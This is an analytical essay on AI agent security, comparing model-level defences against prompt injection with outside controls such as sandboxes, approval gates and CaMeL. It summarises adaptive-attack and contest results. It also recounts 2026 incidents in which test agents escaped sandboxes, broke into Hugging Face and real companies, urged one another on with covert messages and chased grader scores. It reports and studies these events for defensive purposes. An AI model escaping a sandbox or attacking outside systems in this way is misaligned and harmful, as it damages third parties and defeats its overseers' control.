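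Wallsten and Lam warn that if NIST chooses one design for agent identity, every other company will have to build to it, and the company whose design won will have a lasting advantage. They also expect that a voluntary standard would not stay voluntary in practice, because courts could use it to judge negligence, government buyers could require it, and insurers could ask about it. Companies would then adopt outside controls whether or not they thought them effective, as organisations once did with password expiry, and wider adoption would be very weak evidence that the controls work. The comments of March 2026, at least, came before any such pressure from NIST.

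### The weight of eighty filings

A standard formula from statistics gives a feel for how much shared sources and interests matter. Suppose n people each estimate the same quantity, their errors are equally large on average, and the errors of any two people have correlation r. If the variance of one person's error is σ², the average of all n estimates has an error variance of

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

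If the errors were uncorrelated, the variance would be σ²/n. The group is therefore only as accurate as a smaller group of people with uncorrelated errors, whose size is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 80 filings and a correlation of 0.3, this is 80/24.7, or about 3.2.

| Correlation between errors | 8 filings | 80 filings | 937 filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 80 | 937 |
| 0.05 | 5.9 | 16.2 | 19.6 |
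| 0.1 | 4.7 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

However large the group, its effective size never exceeds 1/r. If the correlation r is 0.3, the whole docket provides only slightly more evidence than the 80 filings, and those provide only slightly more than eight filings would. So it hardly matters which of the published counts is right.

Who the additional people are matters much more than how many there are. Another 80 filers of the same kind would raise the effective size only from 3.2 to 3.3, while 80 whose errors were uncorrelated with the first group's would double it to 6.5. Such people would need different training, evidence and customers, and it is not obvious where NIST could find them.

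The 0.3 is an assumption, because nobody has measured the correlation between these filers' errors, and it could well be higher among people who have read the same blog posts and the same attack paper. The formula also applies to averages of numerical estimates, so it is only a rough guide to endorsements of a claim. If three independent engineers each endorse 70% of true claims and 30% of false ones, their agreement on a claim gives a likelihood ratio of about 13, enough to raise its probability from 50% to 93%. This calculation also assumes that all 80 filers endorsed the same claim, which they did not.

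### Two posts that argue from convergence

Dumbris reports that three documents agree on a gate that blocks each new tool until someone approves it, but whether they do depends on what each one requires. The documents are Forrester's AEGIS framework, a list of the ten main risks of the Model Context Protocol from the security community OWASP, and a governance framework from Singapore's media and communications regulator.

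Much of the agreement comes from how Dumbris reads the three sources. He takes the requirement of "controlling access to whitelisted services" from Singapore's framework. OWASP warns about tool servers that nobody has reviewed. Forrester wants agents to have "no persistent access between task sessions". An approval in the design he describes lasts until somebody revokes it, which fits Singapore's phrase well enough, but Forrester seems to want access to end with each task. Under Miller's condition of social calibration, the three bodies agree on the general idea that agents should have limited access to tools, but not on one architecture.

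Dumbris also chose which documents to compare. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 organisations publish frameworks in a year and that each framework has a 30% chance of containing a sentence someone could read as supporting a gate. A writer looking for three such frameworks would find them about 96% of the time. To judge how much evidence his three frameworks provide, a reader would need to know how many others Dumbris could have picked and what they recommend.

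He is right that MCPProxy's developers cannot have copied their design from the three bodies, because they settled on it in 2025, before any of the three published. But he cites the earlier agreement on certificate authorities as a precedent, and the DigiNotar break-in exposed that agreement's weakness.

A second post, in a newsletter on agent security, goes further. Its author says that three fields that had no contact with each other have arrived at the same architecture, in which a deterministic layer decides what a model may do before the model acts. He adds that this kind of convergence occurs only when an idea is true. Most arguments from agreement need this premise but leave it out, and he gives no support for it. Forced password expiry is a counterexample, since thousands of organisations converged on it and it turned out to be bad security practice.

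His three witnesses are himself, his wife and a stranger, and he says they could not have coordinated. But he and his wife, who designs the wording of software, wrote a book together about AI agents and zero trust, so the two of them are far from independent. He recommends the book, which has a foreword by John Kindervag, at the end of the post. He is also building a product of the kind he describes.

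The stranger, who led the team at IBM that created a format for technical documentation, may well have reached his view separately, but it addresses a different problem. He argues that when an agent updates a manual, the edits would be more accurate if software first worked out which parts need changing and gave the model only those. No attacker is involved. The wife makes another point, that plain text files give a model the wording of a rule but not what the rule is, by which the author means such things as who owns it, where it applies and which rule wins when two conflict. Better-organised files might solve her problem without any enforcement. The author turns these observations into one architecture by replacing "documentation" with "tool call".

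He also noticed the stranger's article because it reminded him of his own design, and he would have had no reason to write about articles that did not.

The post describes an incident that is better evidence than the agreement between two spouses and a documentation expert. One night in the author's private laboratory, an agent he had built to divide large tasks among helpers started 47 copies of itself and ran up a $300 bill. Nobody had attacked it, and it was doing what he had designed it to do. He then added a hard limit, a way to shut the agent down and a confirmation step before it spends money. A single incident proves little, but unlike the agreement, this one shows a specific failure that an outside control could prevent.

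### What companies deploy

What people build can be better evidence of their beliefs than what they recommend, because adding a control that annoys users has a downside. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examines 59 academic papers, 21 agent systems in commercial or public use and 26 security plugins, as of April 2026, and sorts the security measures that involve people's intentions into five categories.

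| Measure | Papers | Systems that offer it, out of 21 | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on folders, networks or services | 4 | 16 | Ordinary software |
| Approval of single actions | 5 | 15 | Ordinary software and the user |
| Written policies | 13 | 14 | Often the model itself |
| Labels on data that show how far to trust it | 8 | 0 | Mostly ordinary software |
| Automatic checks of each action against the user's request | 5 | 0 | Usually another model |

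Most companies evidently build outside controls. This gives the outside-control claim some support of a kind that the NIST comments cannot, because these companies paid to build them.

But the support is less solid than the table suggests, because one of the three common measures, a written policy, is usually a model-level defence, although it looks like a rule. In many products the policy is a text file of instructions, such as the one that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code reads, and nothing outside the model enforces it. Wang and colleagues consider relying on such a file no better than asking the agent to promise to behave. If an attacker's text can make the model ignore the user, it can also make the model ignore the file.

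Approval prompts are outside controls, but they work only if the user reads them. A single request to reorganise part of a program can produce dozens of prompts, and Anthropic told NIST that users may come to click through them by habit. Users can avoid the interruptions by choosing "always allow", but this widens the agent's permissions, and only two of the systems offer a way to narrow them again.

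Even limits enforced by software depend on whoever sets them. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database during development work. Wang and colleagues attribute this to an overly broad sandbox configuration that let the agent write to live systems. Default settings also differ widely. OpenAI's Codex runs in a container without network access, while the coding tool Aider has no sandbox.

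Companies have not adopted the strictest designs. The Forum's June brief praises CaMeL, a system that labels each piece of data with its source and enforces rules about what may happen to it. None of the 21 systems offers users labels of this kind, though Wang and colleagues relied on public documents, so a company might use something similar internally. Still, if companies were confident that security rests on the architecture, they would presumably be quicker to ship the architectures with the strongest guarantees. They may have judged that the loss of usefulness was too great, which is a sensible reason but also a sign of how much they leave to the model.

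Wang and colleagues treat the same products as large-scale confirmation that human participation is indispensable, writing that production teams have "independently converged" on measures that involve people. Others cite similar products as confirmation that security lies in the architecture. The pattern supports both conclusions equally well, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

Companies might have converged on approval prompts even if prompts did little for security, because a prompt is easy to build, competitors can copy it in a week, and it makes the user responsible for the decision. Wang and colleagues call current human participation "broken", which fits this explanation at least as well as their own.

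Their finding that no system automatically checks actions against the user's request is consistent with companies still relying partly on the model's behaviour for security. Anthropic told NIST that it trains its models to resist prompt injection and runs classifiers that look for attacks. It also trains Claude to ask when it is unsure what the user wants. Claude puts such questions to the user in 16.4% of its turns when the work is at its most complex, over double the rate for the simplest work. Anthropic would have no security reason to train this habit if it believed that a model's behaviour didn't matter once the sandbox was in place.

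## What tests show about models and outside controls

Engineers' endorsements and companies' products are indirect evidence about agent security. Researchers can also measure how often attackers get past a model and how much harm an outside control prevents when they do.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences. Some of the defences target prompt injection, and others target jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model misbehave. The teams behind most of the twelve had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The paper's results appear to be the source of the 90% figure that two of the NIST filers cited.

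Unlike the old attacks, the new ones adapted to each defence. Over many rounds, a program generated a text, recorded how the defended system responded, and used the result to generate a better text. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online contest. Nasr and his colleagues allowed plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether an attacker could break each defence at all, and they did not try to measure how much computing power an attack needed.

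| Kind of defence | Number tested | How often adaptive attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | 3 | 95% or more |
| Training on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Separate detectors that flag suspicious text | 4 | 71% for one, over 90% for the others |
| Hidden checks that the attacker is assumed not to know | 2 | 95% for one; the other failed in every case |

The original teams had not faked their results, but many had tested their defences on a fixed set of previously published attack texts. On AgentDojo, a standard set of office tasks with planted attacks, these fixed attacks succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time against two of the defences that add instructions, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Against one model trained to resist injection, the success rate was 2% for fixed attacks and 96% for adaptive ones.

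Fixed tests misled the teams in the same direction because a defence can pass them by recognising old attacks. Some teams also trained or tuned their defences on similar texts. A weak defence then scores nearly as well as a strong one. For example, if a strong defence passes 95% of the time and a weak one 90%, a pass is only 1.06 times as likely from the strong defence (a likelihood ratio of 1.06). Teams that test on the same old attacks also leave the same weaknesses in their defences. Knight and Leveson avoided a related problem by giving each program different acceptance tests.

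A few teams had used automated attacks that search for new texts, but they usually ran a general-purpose method with little computing power. Image recognition researchers had been through the same cycle of published defences and quick defeats about a decade earlier. Nasr and colleagues consider the testing of language model defences worse than the testing in that field was then.

The researchers picked the twelve defences and chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each one, so the 90% figure is not an estimate for model-level defences in general. None of the twelve limits what an agent can reach, so the experiment cannot show that outside controls do better. Five of the fourteen researchers had also helped design CaMeL, the system that labels data by its source, so the evidence against model-level defences comes partly from people who built one of the leading alternatives.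 Other researchers can rerun the attacks, however.

On a selected group of tasks, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers, as a group, succeeded every time. So a model that withstands an automated attacker may still fail against a person.

### Thirteen models in the same scenarios

In late 2025 the security company Gray Swan ran a three-week public contest with a $40,000 prize fund. Several model developers took part, along with the UK's AI Security Institute and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which issued the request for comments on agents. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 people tried 271,588 times to attack 13 models.

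In each scenario, the agent had an ordinary task, and the participant could write text in one place that an attacker could plausibly control, such as an email or a code comment. An attack generally counted as a success only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final reply to the user gave no sign of it. Software checked whether the agent had taken the action, and a language model judged whether the reply revealed it.

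Participants' attacks succeeded 8,648 times, and every model failed at least once. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants found a successful attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 main scenarios, and on Opus 4.5 in 13 of them.

These rates overstate the risk in everyday use in one respect, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. A real attacker would have to find that out. The rates understate the risk in another respect, because they leave out most harmful attacks that the user could have noticed. The more robust models carried out the harmful action in roughly 1% to 3% of cases, and often revealed it in their reply.

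Some weaknesses were common to many models. One family of almost identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Attacks that beat Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, while attacks that beat Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest, never worked on Opus 4.5. Using a second model to check the first therefore gives limited protection, because an attack that fools the stronger model will often fool both.

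Dziemian and colleagues conclude from these shared weaknesses that agents need defences in the system around the model. The results support part of that conclusion, since a company can't escape the problem by switching models. But the contest did not test any outside controls, so it is not evidence that they work.

### How far models have improved

Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times, most recently in August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Developers now test new models with the saved attacks and publish the results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a release. The table includes figures from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September. The figures for Anthropic's Mythos 5, released in June, come from Digital Applied (2026), which took them from Anthropic's system card. The Google figures come from Dziemian and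 colleagues, who reran 2,679 successful attacks from their contest.

| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's automated attacker, failures per query | 3.77% (before Astra) | 0.21% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Saved Gray Swan attacks, at least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 8.5% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Adaptive attacks on a coding agent | 2.09% (Claude Opus 4.8) | 0.41% (Claude Mythos 5) |
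| Saved Gray Swan attacks, one attempt each | 45% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 16% (Gemini 3 Pro) |

The rows measure different things, so they don't show which company's model is safest. But within each row, the later model does much better. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark. According to a review of the next release, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, resistance to injection improved again.

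The measured improvement depends on who designed the test. Failures fell by a factor of 18 on OpenAI's measure and about three on Gray Swan's. OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker and tests them with evaluations from the same programme, so its figure may partly reflect practice on similar attacks. Gray Swan's figure is probably a better guide to unfamiliar attacks, but it comes from a fixed set that people wrote in early 2026, before Astra's release. An attacker who could study Astra and adapt would probably do better than 8.5%.

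Google's latest models show how a fixed test can run out of attacks that work. The security company PromptArmor says its *FrontierBreach* benchmark is the only known one with any successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon, a model from November 2026. PromptArmor has an interest in showing that models are vulnerable, but if it is right, a model that had resisted every other known benchmark failed against newly written attacks.

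Cheaper models can be less robust. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, writes that OpenAI reported 97.13% robustness to injected instructions for GPT-6 Sol. If both models took the same test, Sol fails nearly 14 times as often as Astra. Gray Swan's November contest covered injection and other kinds of misbehaviour. According to the company's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against the most robust of 24 models and 11.4% against the least robust.

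New releases can also be worse in some respects. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI found its November models less resistant to jailbreaks and adjusted when the models refuse high-risk requests.

An attacker can try many times, so even a low failure rate may not be low enough. If attempts were independent, a model that fails on 0.21% of them would have an 88% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 attempts. Like the failures of separately written programs, a model's failures are not independent, because some scenarios are harder than others. Opus 4.5 resisted every attempt in 24 of the 37 scenarios and failed repeatedly in some of the rest. An attacker therefore gains much more by looking for scenarios where the model is weak than by repeating attempts where it is strong.

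### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

CaMeL starts from the assumption that a model which reads untrusted text may do whatever that text asks. Edoardo Debenedetti and nine colleagues published the design in 2025. Suppose a user asks the mail agent to find the time of Thursday's meeting and send it to a colleague, Priya. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the design, the work goes as follows:

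1. A planning model reads the user's request and no emails. It writes a short program that searches the mail, extracts the time and sends it to Priya.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs this program and makes all the tool calls.
3. When the program needs the time, the interpreter gives the email to a second model. This model has no tools and can only return the value.
4. The interpreter stores the value with tags that record where it came from and who may read it.
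5. Before each tool call, a policy function examines the tool, the inputs and their tags, and either allows the call or denies it.

If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's tax documents, the second model may be completely fooled. But the program has no step that forwards documents, and the second model cannot add one. The attacker can only change the value the second model returns, such as by giving a wrong time. If the user's task requires taking an address from an email, the address carries a tag showing its source, and a policy can block private files from being sent there.

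*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a simpler sandbox lets an agent send mail at all, an injected instruction can still leak data in a plausible message. CaMeL can permit one email and block another because it tracks where their contents came from.

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text cannot change the plan or cause a data flow that the policy forbids, but only if the interpreter has no faults and someone has written the right policy. *Operationalizing CaMeL* also criticises the use of Python for the plans, because even CaMeL's restricted version has features that make it hard to prove where information can flow.

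CaMeL's designers reported that it completed 77% of the ordinary tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without protection. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) adds that it stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo. That result is weak evidence on its own, because other defences had also done well on those attacks and then failed against adaptive ones. CaMeL's design is better evidence, because anyone can check that the second model cannot call a tool, whatever an attacker writes.

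The design does not fit some requests, such as "do what my accountant's email asks", because nobody can write the plan without reading the email. The agent must then refuse, ask the user, or let the email influence its actions. Teams of agents raise another problem because they pass text to one another, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the design to cover them.

### A gate, an executor and a sandbox

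CaMeL concentrates on untrusted text. Qishuai Jing, an independent researcher in China, studied what happens after an agent has decided to do something dangerous. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) applies an old accounting rule that nobody may both propose and approve a sensitive operation. A planner proposes each action, and a gate allows it, refuses it or asks a person. An executor checks the approval again before running the action, and an auditor reviews the records.

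Jing assumed that the agent was the adversary or that an attacker fully controlled it. His results therefore show how much outside controls prevent when the model gives no protection. The main test used 117 dangerous commands whose wording hid what they did.

| Setup | Dangerous commands that got through |
|---|---|
| The agent acts directly | 98.3% |
| A gate checks the text of each command | 43.6% |
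| All four roles | 30.8% |
| All four roles, inside a sandbox | 7.7% |

The sandbox alone accounts for the last step, from 36 commands to 9. Jing partly simulated the sandbox for this table, so he also ran 88 commands with the real one switched on and off. It blocked 45 that ran without it, and no command ran only when it was on. In a related test, one command deleted a file outside the permitted area because the sandbox did not prevent deletions on a different disk volume.

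The controls also stopped 6 of 54 legitimate tasks, or 11.1%. With so few tasks, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 22%. Jing traces the refusals to mismatched settings, since the gate allowed some locations that the sandbox did not. A more careful setup might avoid many of these refusals.

For comparison, Jing told three language models to require approval before any dangerous action and asked them to judge 59 of the disguised commands. By his count, they let through between 90% and 100% of them. However, he counted a model's request for confirmation as permission because he assumed that an agent working alone would approve its own request. The models would have done better with a careful person answering. Jing applied the same rule to the gate, so the rule does not in principle favour the gate, but the two tests used different samples.

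The person who built the system wrote the fixed list of 117 commands. As with the twelve broken defences, an attacker who studied the gate might get far more than 7.7% of commands through. An advantage of outside controls is that their owner can fix a particular hole for good, but somebody has to find it first.

Jing's tests uncovered four defects in his own system, none of which he had found by reviewing the design. In one, the agent could replace a file after the gate approved it and before the executor ran it. Two of seven such replacements deleted a decoy file. After he tied each approval to the exact contents of the file, none of the seven ran. Ten engineers could all have correctly endorsed this design even though the working system let the attack through.

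### What a permission check cannot decide

An action can be authorised and still be based on a false claim. Suppose a company lets an agent pay approved suppliers up to $5,000. An approved supplier sends a $4,000 invoice for 40 chairs that it says it has delivered, but none have arrived. The supplier is approved and the amount is below the limit, so the payment passes every check. CaMeL's tags would show that the claim came from the supplier, but all invoices come from suppliers, so a policy that refused such claims would block all payments.

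The company could require each invoice to match an entry in the warehouse's delivery records. That would stop this payment, but security would then depend on the accuracy of those records, which another agent may be compiling from the suppliers' delivery notes. For other bills, such as a consultant's fee for good advice, no record would settle whether the company should pay.

The Gray Swan contest deliberately used harmful actions that were close to the agent's task. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to find urgent email, and an attacker gets the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. An agent that sorts mail needs permission to mark messages as read, so only its judgement about which messages matter can protect the user.

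OpenAI tested how much that judgement varies between models. It placed several of them in the same simulated workplaces, with email, sales software and other tools, and gave them ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. Every task could be completed safely. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended harmful outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, in 18.8% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 3.4%. OpenAI then added a model-level defence, written instructions about when to ask the user first, and the rates fell to 8.0% and 3.0%.

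A model's behaviour also affects how much the outside controls have to stop. In another of OpenAI's tests, the models met a barrier such as an "access denied" message. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of cases and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI had switched off other safeguards that might have stopped the models. But an agent that keeps trying to get past a flawed barrier is more likely to find the flaw than one that stops and reports the problem.

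### Attack probability and reachable damage

Model-level defences and outside controls reduce different parts of the same product:

expected harm = probability that an attack succeeds × damage the agent can then do

The figures below are invented. An attacker who takes over a company's mail agent can do $1 million of damage in a year without outside controls, or $20,000 with limits on recipients, files and payments. The first row describes a weak model, the second a strong one, and the third a model that looked strong on a fixed test but faces an attacker who adapts.

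| Chance of a successful attack in a year | Expected harm without outside controls | Expected harm with them |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $200,000 | $4,000 |
| 2% | $20,000 | $400 |
| 95% | $950,000 | $19,000 |

Halving either factor in the formula halves the expected harm, but the owner doesn't know both factors equally well. Nasr and colleagues showed that a success rate measured at 1% or 2% can turn out to be over 95%. If that happens, the company without outside controls loses almost all the benefit of its strong model, while the company with them still cannot lose more than $20,000, provided the limits work.

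The limits also block some useful work. Suppose the agent's work is worth $50,000 a year and the limits block 11% of it, which costs $5,500. With a strong model, they reduce expected harm by $19,600, so they are worth having. If the agent could do only $100,000 of damage without them, they would save $1,600, which is less than they cost. The owner could then reasonably do without them if he trusted the 2% figure. But if the true figure were 95%, they would save $76,000.

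The agent can do the remaining $20,000 of damage through permitted actions, such as paying a false invoice. The company cannot prevent this damage without also taking away work it wants the agent to do. For this part of the risk, the better model reduces expected harm from $4,000 to $400.

### The three claims after the tests

The insufficiency claim is very well supported for the models tested this thoroughly. All 13 models in the contest failed against skilled people who kept trying, and GPT-6 Astra failed against some attacks that nobody had tailored to it. Models are improving quickly, so the claim could become false, but a perfect score on last year's attacks would not refute it.

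The outside-control claim is also well supported for agents that can cause large losses. An outside control limits the damage even when the owner has badly misjudged the model, and in Jing's experiment ordinary software stopped most dangerous commands with no help from the model. The evidence is weaker that the claim holds for every agent. If nearly all the harm an agent could do would come from judgements it must be free to make, a permission check may hardly reduce the risk. Human review might reduce it, but only if the reviewer can see something the agent has missed.

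The architecture-only claim is false if it is about harm. OpenAI's models worked in the same environments with the same permissions, and one caused more than five times as many harmful outcomes as another. Even if those environments had weak controls, stricter ones could have removed the difference entirely only by blocking every action that might do harm in the wrong circumstances, including the payments and emails the agent is there to handle. None of these studies ran several complete agents behind the same strict controls, and Jing leaves that experiment to future work.

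## The 2026 agent break-ins and two communities' readings of them

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that models under test had reached real computer systems outside the test. These incidents, though unplanned, show how capable models behaved when an outside control failed or was missing. Security engineers and AI safety researchers largely disagreed about what had gone wrong.

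In every case the testers were measuring how well models could break into computers, so they had switched off the filters that normally stop a model from helping with cyberattacks. They had also told the agents to attack something, and the agents went on to attack people and organisations outside the exercise.

### A barrier that failed

OpenAI intended its test sandboxes to have no internet access, only a connection to a shared internal service that supplied software. According to OpenAI's August technical report, an agent left a note for other agents on this service on 12 May, and by 26 May agents had used the service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this at the time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a test, but the on-call staff advised that it didn't need to be stopped. Agents overloaded the service on 4 July. OpenAI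 repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July, and the next day agents were back on the internet.

Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, looking for material that would help them pass their test. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI spotted suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and said so publicly on 21 July. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

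### Barriers that were missing

The news led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs, and it published its findings on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each incident, a model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, which means breaking into a practice machine to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model was told in its instructions that there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that had built the exercises had left the connection open.

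Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it. An unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in records that its first search had missed.

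AISI had given its agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. No agent tried to break out of the sandbox. Bhushan (2026) writes in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* that the agent could do more than it had authority to do.

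| Tester | Barrier to the internet | How the tester found out | Damage outside the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | In place, but agents got past it | A security alert on 19 July, after weeks of earlier signs | Agents broke into Hugging Face and copied private data |
| Anthropic | Missing by mistake | A search of old records, up to seven months later | Agents broke into real organisations and took credentials and data |
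| AISI | Left open on purpose | A security alert on 28 July, within three days | None found |

### Neglected basics

Many security engineers blame the break-ins on careless laboratories. In October, the trade publication CSO Online interviewed half a dozen security professionals. According to *The Agents Didn't Go Rogue* (Hermes, 2026), a summary posted from a blog account labelled as a bot, they concluded that the break-ins were not misalignment and that the laboratories had skipped basic precautions. Experts in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) similarly blamed preventable weaknesses in test environments that people had built. A practitioner quoted in IT Brew's *Should IT pros worry about rogue AI agents?* described incidents such as OpenAI's as "purely governance and operational failure". Sancho (2026), a threat researcher at the security company TrendAI,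 argues in *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* that security teams should concentrate on what an AI system is allowed to access.

The record supports much of this. OpenAI had at least three chances to act before the agents reached Hugging Face: in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. Anthropic concedes that checking every route to the internet beforehand, or watching the logs during the tests, would have helped reveal the open connection sooner. AISI had not built any live monitoring for this evaluation.

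Some versions of the reading claim more than the facts support. Obsidian Security's *The Frontier Models Were Doing Their Jobs* denies any alignment failure at either company and attributes both companies' incidents to a misconfiguration. That was Anthropic's position in July. But OpenAI's agents got out through previously unknown flaws in a service that was there for a good reason.

Other practitioners said they had seen such behaviour before. Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) quotes one as saying that the laboratories' "fear-mongering" was causing "a collective eye roll" in the profession. Evan Peña, co-founder of the security startup Armadin, described an agent that tried to break out of the virtual machine hosting a simple exercise because it reasoned that the answer might be on the system behind it. But familiar behaviour can still be a fault in the model, and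 Peña's remedies included attempts to change how the agent behaves, by giving it rules of engagement and more context.

### Misaligned models

AI safety researchers paid more attention to what the models had tried to do. The most detailed statement of their reading is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which lists four patterns of misalignment: cheating to raise a score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and taking on other agents' goals.

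The agents' persistence is easiest to see in the figures. The main test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the break-in. Most of the agents already had the answer they were supposed to find, but they had inferred from online documents that the grader would also check how they found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

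The agents also influenced one another. One wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent continued as though somebody with authority had approved. Other agents read the same messages and declined to take part, and one of them wrote that breaking into Hugging Face was "clearly unethical".

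Outside the laboratories, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complains that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the incident implied. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* recalls sceptics arguing that AI would be dangerous only if someone "magically" obtained billions of dollars' worth of computing power. Companies then obtained it by ordinary means. People who remember those arguments are likely to ask, after a new incident, what a stronger model would do.

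### Why each group would agree anyway

An agent can break into an outside system only if it tries to and the barriers against it are missing or too weak. Security engineers learn to look for the failed barrier, because they usually can't control an attacker's motives and a review that only blamed the intruder would be useless. Safety researchers learn to read a model's reasoning and ask why it chose what it did. Both groups will therefore find what they look for in almost any such incident.

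Suppose 95% of security professionals would blame neglected basics if those were the main cause, and 85% would do so if they were not. One such verdict has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1. Even if six verdicts are independent, their combined ratio is about 1.9, which raises a 50% probability to 66%. The percentages are invented, but the same calculation applies to six safety researchers who blame alignment.

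"Main cause" is also ambiguous when removing either cause would have prevented the harm. The two groups can agree on every fact about what went wrong in July and still disagree about which cause to spend next year's money on, because that depends on the cost and reliability of the two remedies.

Jobs and business interests push in the same directions, though this doesn't make either reading false. *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams* (Alspach, 2026) reports that executives at security vendors and resellers believe businesses can no longer assume an AI provider's built-in safeguards will meet their needs. These executives sell alternatives to those safeguards. An alignment reading brings more attention and funding to people who work on alignment, and Platformer's columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

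A concession is more informative when it goes against a group's habits. In Anthropic's alignment assessment, people who study model behaviour state that the company's incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Both professions therefore accept that isolation would have prevented those cases, and their agreement comes closer to meeting Miller's condition of social diversity than six more interviews with security professionals would.

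### How Anthropic changed its account

In July, Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs the model. Anthropic said the models had been following instructions and had been wrongly told that nothing they could reach was real. In their written reasoning, they kept describing the internet as a simulation. The newest model had stopped once it recognised a real target, which gave the company "cautious optimism". Anthropic still thought that Mythos 5 had gone too far, regardless of what it believed.

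Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated 31 August, announced changes to its safeguards while a deeper analysis was under way. Anthropic published that analysis on 9 September and judged the behaviour misaligned. The two faults it named were biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task.

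If a false belief explained the attacks, as in the July account, correcting the belief should have stopped them, and Anthropic could test this. Researchers reran the models from points partway through the incidents and edited the evidence the models saw. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when they added clues that it had no authorisation. Mythos 5 acknowledged the possible harm more often when they made it clearer that its surroundings were real, but it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

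They also showed individual pieces of the same evidence to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the history of the task, and these copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. The unreleased model's decision to stop had been the best news in July, but it may have been luck, because the model kept attacking in most reruns.

Anthropic now says it was wrong to speak so confidently about Claude's beliefs when its only evidence was Claude's own statements. In July it had treated a model's written reasoning as testimony. But a model that says its surroundings are simulated whenever that lets it continue would write the same thing in a real network and in a fake one, so what it writes is almost no evidence of which one it is in.

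In experiments with a rebuilt version of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted only after stating, correctly this time, that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the 30% means for real systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

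Either account could have served Anthropic's interests, so those interests do not readily explain the change. The July account put much of the blame on a test set-up rather than on the product. The September account was more embarrassing, but it also fits the company's public argument for pacing the development of AI. The reruns are a better reason to accept the later account, since the earlier one predicted a result that did not occur.

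### Whether a sandbox is enough

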